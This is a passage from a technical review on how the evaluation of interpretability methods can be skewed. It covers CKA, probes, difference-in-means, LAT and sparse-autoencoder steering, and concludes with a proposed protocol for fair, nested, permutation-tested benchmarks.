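Pairing the passages matters more. Fifty matched pairs contain as many labels as one hundred unpaired passages, but they also show which variation to ignore. In the earlier three-coordinate layer, using matched pairs raised LAT's AUROC from about 0.5 to nearly 1. A benchmark could therefore rank LAT last or near the top, depending on whether it supplies matched pairs.

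Correlating the scores avoids some of these conversions. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) does this for eight vision models, using probes that estimate physical measurements from images. It reports a rank correlation of 0.03 between two models' CKA and the difference in their probes' accuracy. One pair with a CKA of 0.881 differed by 0.033 in the share of variance explained, more than the 0.008 difference between a pair with a CKA of 0.412. Many of the models had similar probe scores, so there was little variation for CKA to correlate with.

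Klabunde and colleagues ran a similar test on networks that differed only in their training seed. CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06 for BERT on film reviews and 0.36 for an image network. Ding and colleagues had found correlations of about 0.9 when they also varied the layer. Whether CKA seems to agree with probes thus depends largely on what the experimenter varies.

### Small changes that reorder the methods

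Even how the activations are prepared can change the outcome. Klabunde and colleagues included two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale each representation to the same overall size. On one graph network, the researchers tested whether models with less similar representations also gave less similar outputs. The correlation was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without it.

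The choice of layer can have a similar effect. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which gives the AxBench results, includes ReFT-r1, a trained method that learns one direction for both detection and steering. ReFT-r1 had the highest AUROC at three of the four layers tested, including 0.966 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. At layer 31 of the same model it scored 0.869, well below the 0.943 for prompting. On average it ranks third, behind difference-in-means and the probe, but it would have ranked first in a test of layer 20 alone.

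### PoolBench and the combination of tokens

Agarwal tested 19 ways of pooling, which means combining the activations of a passage's tokens into one vector. The data cover 17 concepts and 37,693 passages of real text, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. The three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, have 7 to 9 billion parameters. A separate comparison varied how the concept direction was built and averaged over all the pooling rules. Some of the AUROCs were:

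| What varied | Option | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Hierarchical windows | 0.780 |
| Pooling | Mean over all tokens | 0.770 |
| Pooling | Last token | 0.764 |
| Pooling | First token | 0.502 |
| Direction | Difference-in-means | 0.737 |
| Direction | Logistic regression | 0.731 |
| Direction | PCA | 0.706 |
| Direction | RepE | 0.591 |

The paper attributes the pooling scores to a logistic probe, but their average over the 19 rules, 0.737, matches the figure for difference-in-means.

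Agarwal concludes that how the direction is constructed matters about nine times as much as pooling. This ratio divides the gap between the best and worst directions (0.147) by the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token (0.016). The gap between the best and worst pooling rules is much larger, at 0.278, because the worst rule uses the first token, which in these models cannot contain information about the text after it. The gap between the two best directions is only 0.006. Whether direction or pooling matters more therefore depends on which options one considers reasonable.

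As on AxBench, we can conclude little about the full LAT procedure from the low RepE score. Agarwal characterises RepE by its normalisation of each pair's difference, and the passages are ordinary text rather than answers to a template about the concept.

Hierarchical pooling improves only slightly on the last token on average, but the gain differs greatly between concepts. On six concepts of middling difficulty, such as toxicity and deference, it beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 in every model. This is a practical reason to try more than the last token.

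Five concepts scored far lower. Causation averaged 0.389, hedging 0.405, contrast 0.408 and legal formality 0.412, and the fifth was negation density. Agarwal calls these scores near chance and concludes that the layer doesn't represent the concepts well enough for any pooling rule to help. But with 700 examples per class, the standard error at chance is only about 0.015, so a score of 0.39 is much too far below chance to be random variation.

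Matched pairs may explain this. The negatives for these concepts are rewritten positives, so the two activations in a pair may be almost the same vector u, measured from the overall mean. If cross-validation puts the positive in the training set and its partner in the test set, the difference-in-means vector contains u/n, where n is the number of positive training examples. This adds ‖u‖²/n to the held-out negative's score. If the negative is in the training set instead, the held-out positive loses about the same amount. When the concept's own effect is small, negatives therefore score higher than positives.

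Keeping both members of a pair in the same fold prevents this. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does so when choosing its detection layer. Without that precaution, researchers could wrongly conclude from a benchmark that a concept is missing. Scores below 0.5 also distort an average, since a method that moves from 0.40 to 0.45 gains five points by moving closer to chance.

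Many of the easy concepts have a different problem, which is that their positives and negatives come from different sources. The positives for "bureaucratic" are summaries of bills and the negatives are Yelp reviews. For "academic tone", the positives are abstracts of scientific papers and the negatives are Reddit posts. Agarwal used separate sources to stop detectors from learning the domain, but this split lets a detector predict the label from the domain. The score of 0.945 for "bureaucratic" could come from recognising reviews.

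The check on layers is also weaker than it looks. Across all combinations of concept and pooling rule, the scores at different layers had rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990. But scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 across concepts, while most of the sensible pooling rules were within about 0.02 of each other. If easy concepts stayed easy at every layer, the correlation would stay high even if the ranking of the pooling rules changed. The layer used was the best of three for mean pooling, which may have disadvantaged the last token, since Batra and colleagues found that mean pooling and the last token often work best at different depths.

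### How sparse autoencoders caught up on AxBench

AxBench reported that simple methods steered better than features from sparse autoencoders. The relabelled features of Jørgensen and Hansen did much better, but the labels were not the only change:

| Choice | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Fixed in advance, from automatic feature descriptions | The 50 best matches between features and Stack Exchange tags |
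| Steering strength | One value for all features | A separate value for each feature |
| Autoencoders | More features active per token | About 10 or 11 active per token |
| Baselines | Run on AxBench's concepts | Mostly scores carried over from AxBench |

Their procedure treats each feature as a detector. It calculates the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active, predicts a tag when that share exceeds a threshold, and scores these predictions with an adjusted F1. The adjustment assumes that only one post in 1,000 has the tag, which heavily penalises false alarms. The procedure also drops features that seem to have little effect on the output and tags with fewer than 50 posts.

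Using a separate strength for each feature could matter a great deal. If one feature works best at 150 and another at 450, a shared value of 300 may be too strong for the first and too weak for the second. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 on 20 instructions per feature and used cross-validation, so no score came from instructions used to choose the strength. They also held out one of their two layers and four of their eleven forums when tuning the labelling procedure.

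They tested two of their changes separately. Sparser autoencoders made little difference, and the filter for effects on the output helped modestly. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier. But the gap between features and prompting mostly closed on the grade for including the concept, so easier concepts don't explain the whole improvement.

The result shows that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen features can do. It doesn't show that these features steer better than difference-in-means on the same concepts, because the difference-in-means score comes from the original concept list with a shared strength. A direct comparison would need to give both methods the same tags, posts and search for a strength, and to keep the tags that have no good feature.

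### Unequal tuning

Comparing methods at the same setting can be unfair. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model can locate a vector that researchers have injected into its activations. At one injection setting used for both methods, a probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model's own answers were right 37.7% of the time. At the setting that worked best for the model's answers, they were right 89.6% of the time. Testing only at the shared setting would have made the model seem mostly unable to do the task.

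The choice of layer can favour one method in the same way. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares five probes at the layer where difference-in-means did best in cross-validation on the training data. Difference-in-means takes little compute to fit at 32 layers, but the other probes might have done better at a different layer.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares ten lie-detection probes on Llama 3.3 70B, shows how much the rule for choosing a layer can affect the results. The general rule chose layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes, so the researchers used a different rule for those two, which chose layers 22 and 36. For one probe, moving from layer 5 to layer 36 raised one AUROC from 0.505 to 0.956 and lowered another from 0.292 to 0.000. An AUROC of zero means the probe separates the two classes perfectly but with the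 wrong sign. The paper reports results for both layers, and neither rule is better on every test.

### Reporting the best of many layers

A method tried at many layers has more chances to get a high score by luck. Suppose that 32 layers are equally good and that each measured AUROC has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 32 scores will exceed the true value by 0.041 on average, compared with 0.017 for the highest of three. A method reported at the best of 32 layers could therefore beat an equally good baseline at a fixed layer by about 0.04. In practice, layers share test examples and have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller.

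Ermellino and colleagues observe that earlier single-layer methods typically chose the layer by performance on the whole test set. The resulting bias varies widely between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured it for networks trained on brain recordings, across 36 combinations of model, starting weights and dataset. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most.

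The correction also reversed the conclusion in nine of the 36 cases. In these, a middle layer had appeared to beat the output layer, but the layer selected on validation data was worse than the output layer by more than 0.01. A middle layer still beat the output layer in eleven cases. The largest of these gains was 0.202, but a network with random weights showed the same curve, so the gain came from the architecture rather than from training.

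In language models the effect can be much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and found that the highest accuracy exceeded the accuracy of properly selected layers by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. For Qwen2-7B, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.905 with separate selection and 0.910 without it. However, the second figure used a fixed number of dimensions rather than the number that did best on the test data, so the difference may understate the usual bias.

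A bias of 0.01 is harmless when a probe beats guessing by 0.4, but it matters when the gap is only 0.006, as it is between difference-in-means and logistic regression on PoolBench.

### Concepts and models in the tests

A benchmark built only on artificial data can be too easy to show differences between methods. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested GPT-2 Small and BERT on two kinds of data about social bias. On artificial counterfactual pairs, the AUROC was close to 1 at every layer, so the choice of layer seemed irrelevant. On mixed data, choosing the best layer instead of the last one gained 0.9 to 6.0 points, and in five of eight cases the best layer was the first or second.

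The number of concepts also limits precision. If the gap between two methods varies from concept to concept with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average gap has a standard error of 0.012 with 17 concepts and 0.002 with 500. Adding passages for the same 17 concepts wouldn't remove this uncertainty. It also wouldn't show how the result changes with a new training run. Measuring that requires training several models, and Klabunde and colleagues trained only five or ten per group for most of their tests.

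The models in these benchmarks are also far smaller than today's leading systems. AxBench used models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Ermellino and colleagues used none above 3 billion. The ranking could change with size, and the existing comparisons can't show whether it does. For example, if a concept accounts for more of the variance in larger models, LAT on unmatched data would improve more than a probe that already detects the concept well.

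### A protocol for a fair test

A fair test would treat the three jobs separately and give each method the same resources. It could work as follows.

1. Use concepts whose location is known. One way is to inject a known vector at a known layer, as in the introspection study. An injection that adds the same vector every time favours linear detectors and is invisible to CKA between conditions, so the test also needs concepts that a network has learned through training. For natural concepts, interventions should first confirm which layers and directions affect the relevant behaviour.

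2. Give every method the same label budget, such as 20, 200 and 2,000 labelled texts. Labels used to choose a sign, layer, penalty or threshold count towards the budget. Run the test once with matched pairs for all methods and once without them. Each method should also get the same number of settings to try.

3. Nest the selection. Split the data into five outer folds and keep matched texts together. Within each outer training set, use inner folds to choose the layer, pooling rule and other settings, then freeze them and score the outer test fold. With 32 layers and five inner folds, this takes 800 fits per method for each combination of other settings, which is manageable for linear methods. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) freezes its layer in this way before using its test data. Its rule never looks at whether an intervention works, so success at that layer can't be a result of the selection.

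4. Test on shifted data. Some test texts should come from new topics, formats and sources, and some should break the usual link between the concept and its accompaniments. Report these scores separately from those on familiar data. A control model can show how much the prompts alone reveal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe to predict how a model with 70 billion parameters would respond, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866. An identical probe on a model with one billion parameters, which had not produced the responses, reached 0.72.

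5. Report a separate result for each job. For localisation, measure how often a method finds the planted layer or direction. For layer selection, report the gap to the oracle layer, separately for reading and steering. For detection, report AUROC and the share of positives caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. CKA between layers would take part only in the first two. An early comparison, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, already scored classification, steering and removal separately.

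6. Repeat the selection in the permutation test. Shuffle the labels within groups of similar topic and format, using the same shuffle at every layer. Then run the whole procedure again, including the choice of layer, and record the final score. Testing each layer on its own isn't enough: with 32 independent layers and a 5% threshold, at least one would pass by luck 81% of the time.

For similarity between two networks, the shuffle applies to the correspondence between inputs instead of the labels. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) turns the result into a calibrated score. If τ is a threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed and s is the observed similarity, with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

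max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

A CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25 if τ is 0.80, and 0.83 if τ is 0.10. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes the maximum over all pairs of layers after every shuffle, as it does for the real data, so τ rises to account for the search over layer pairs.
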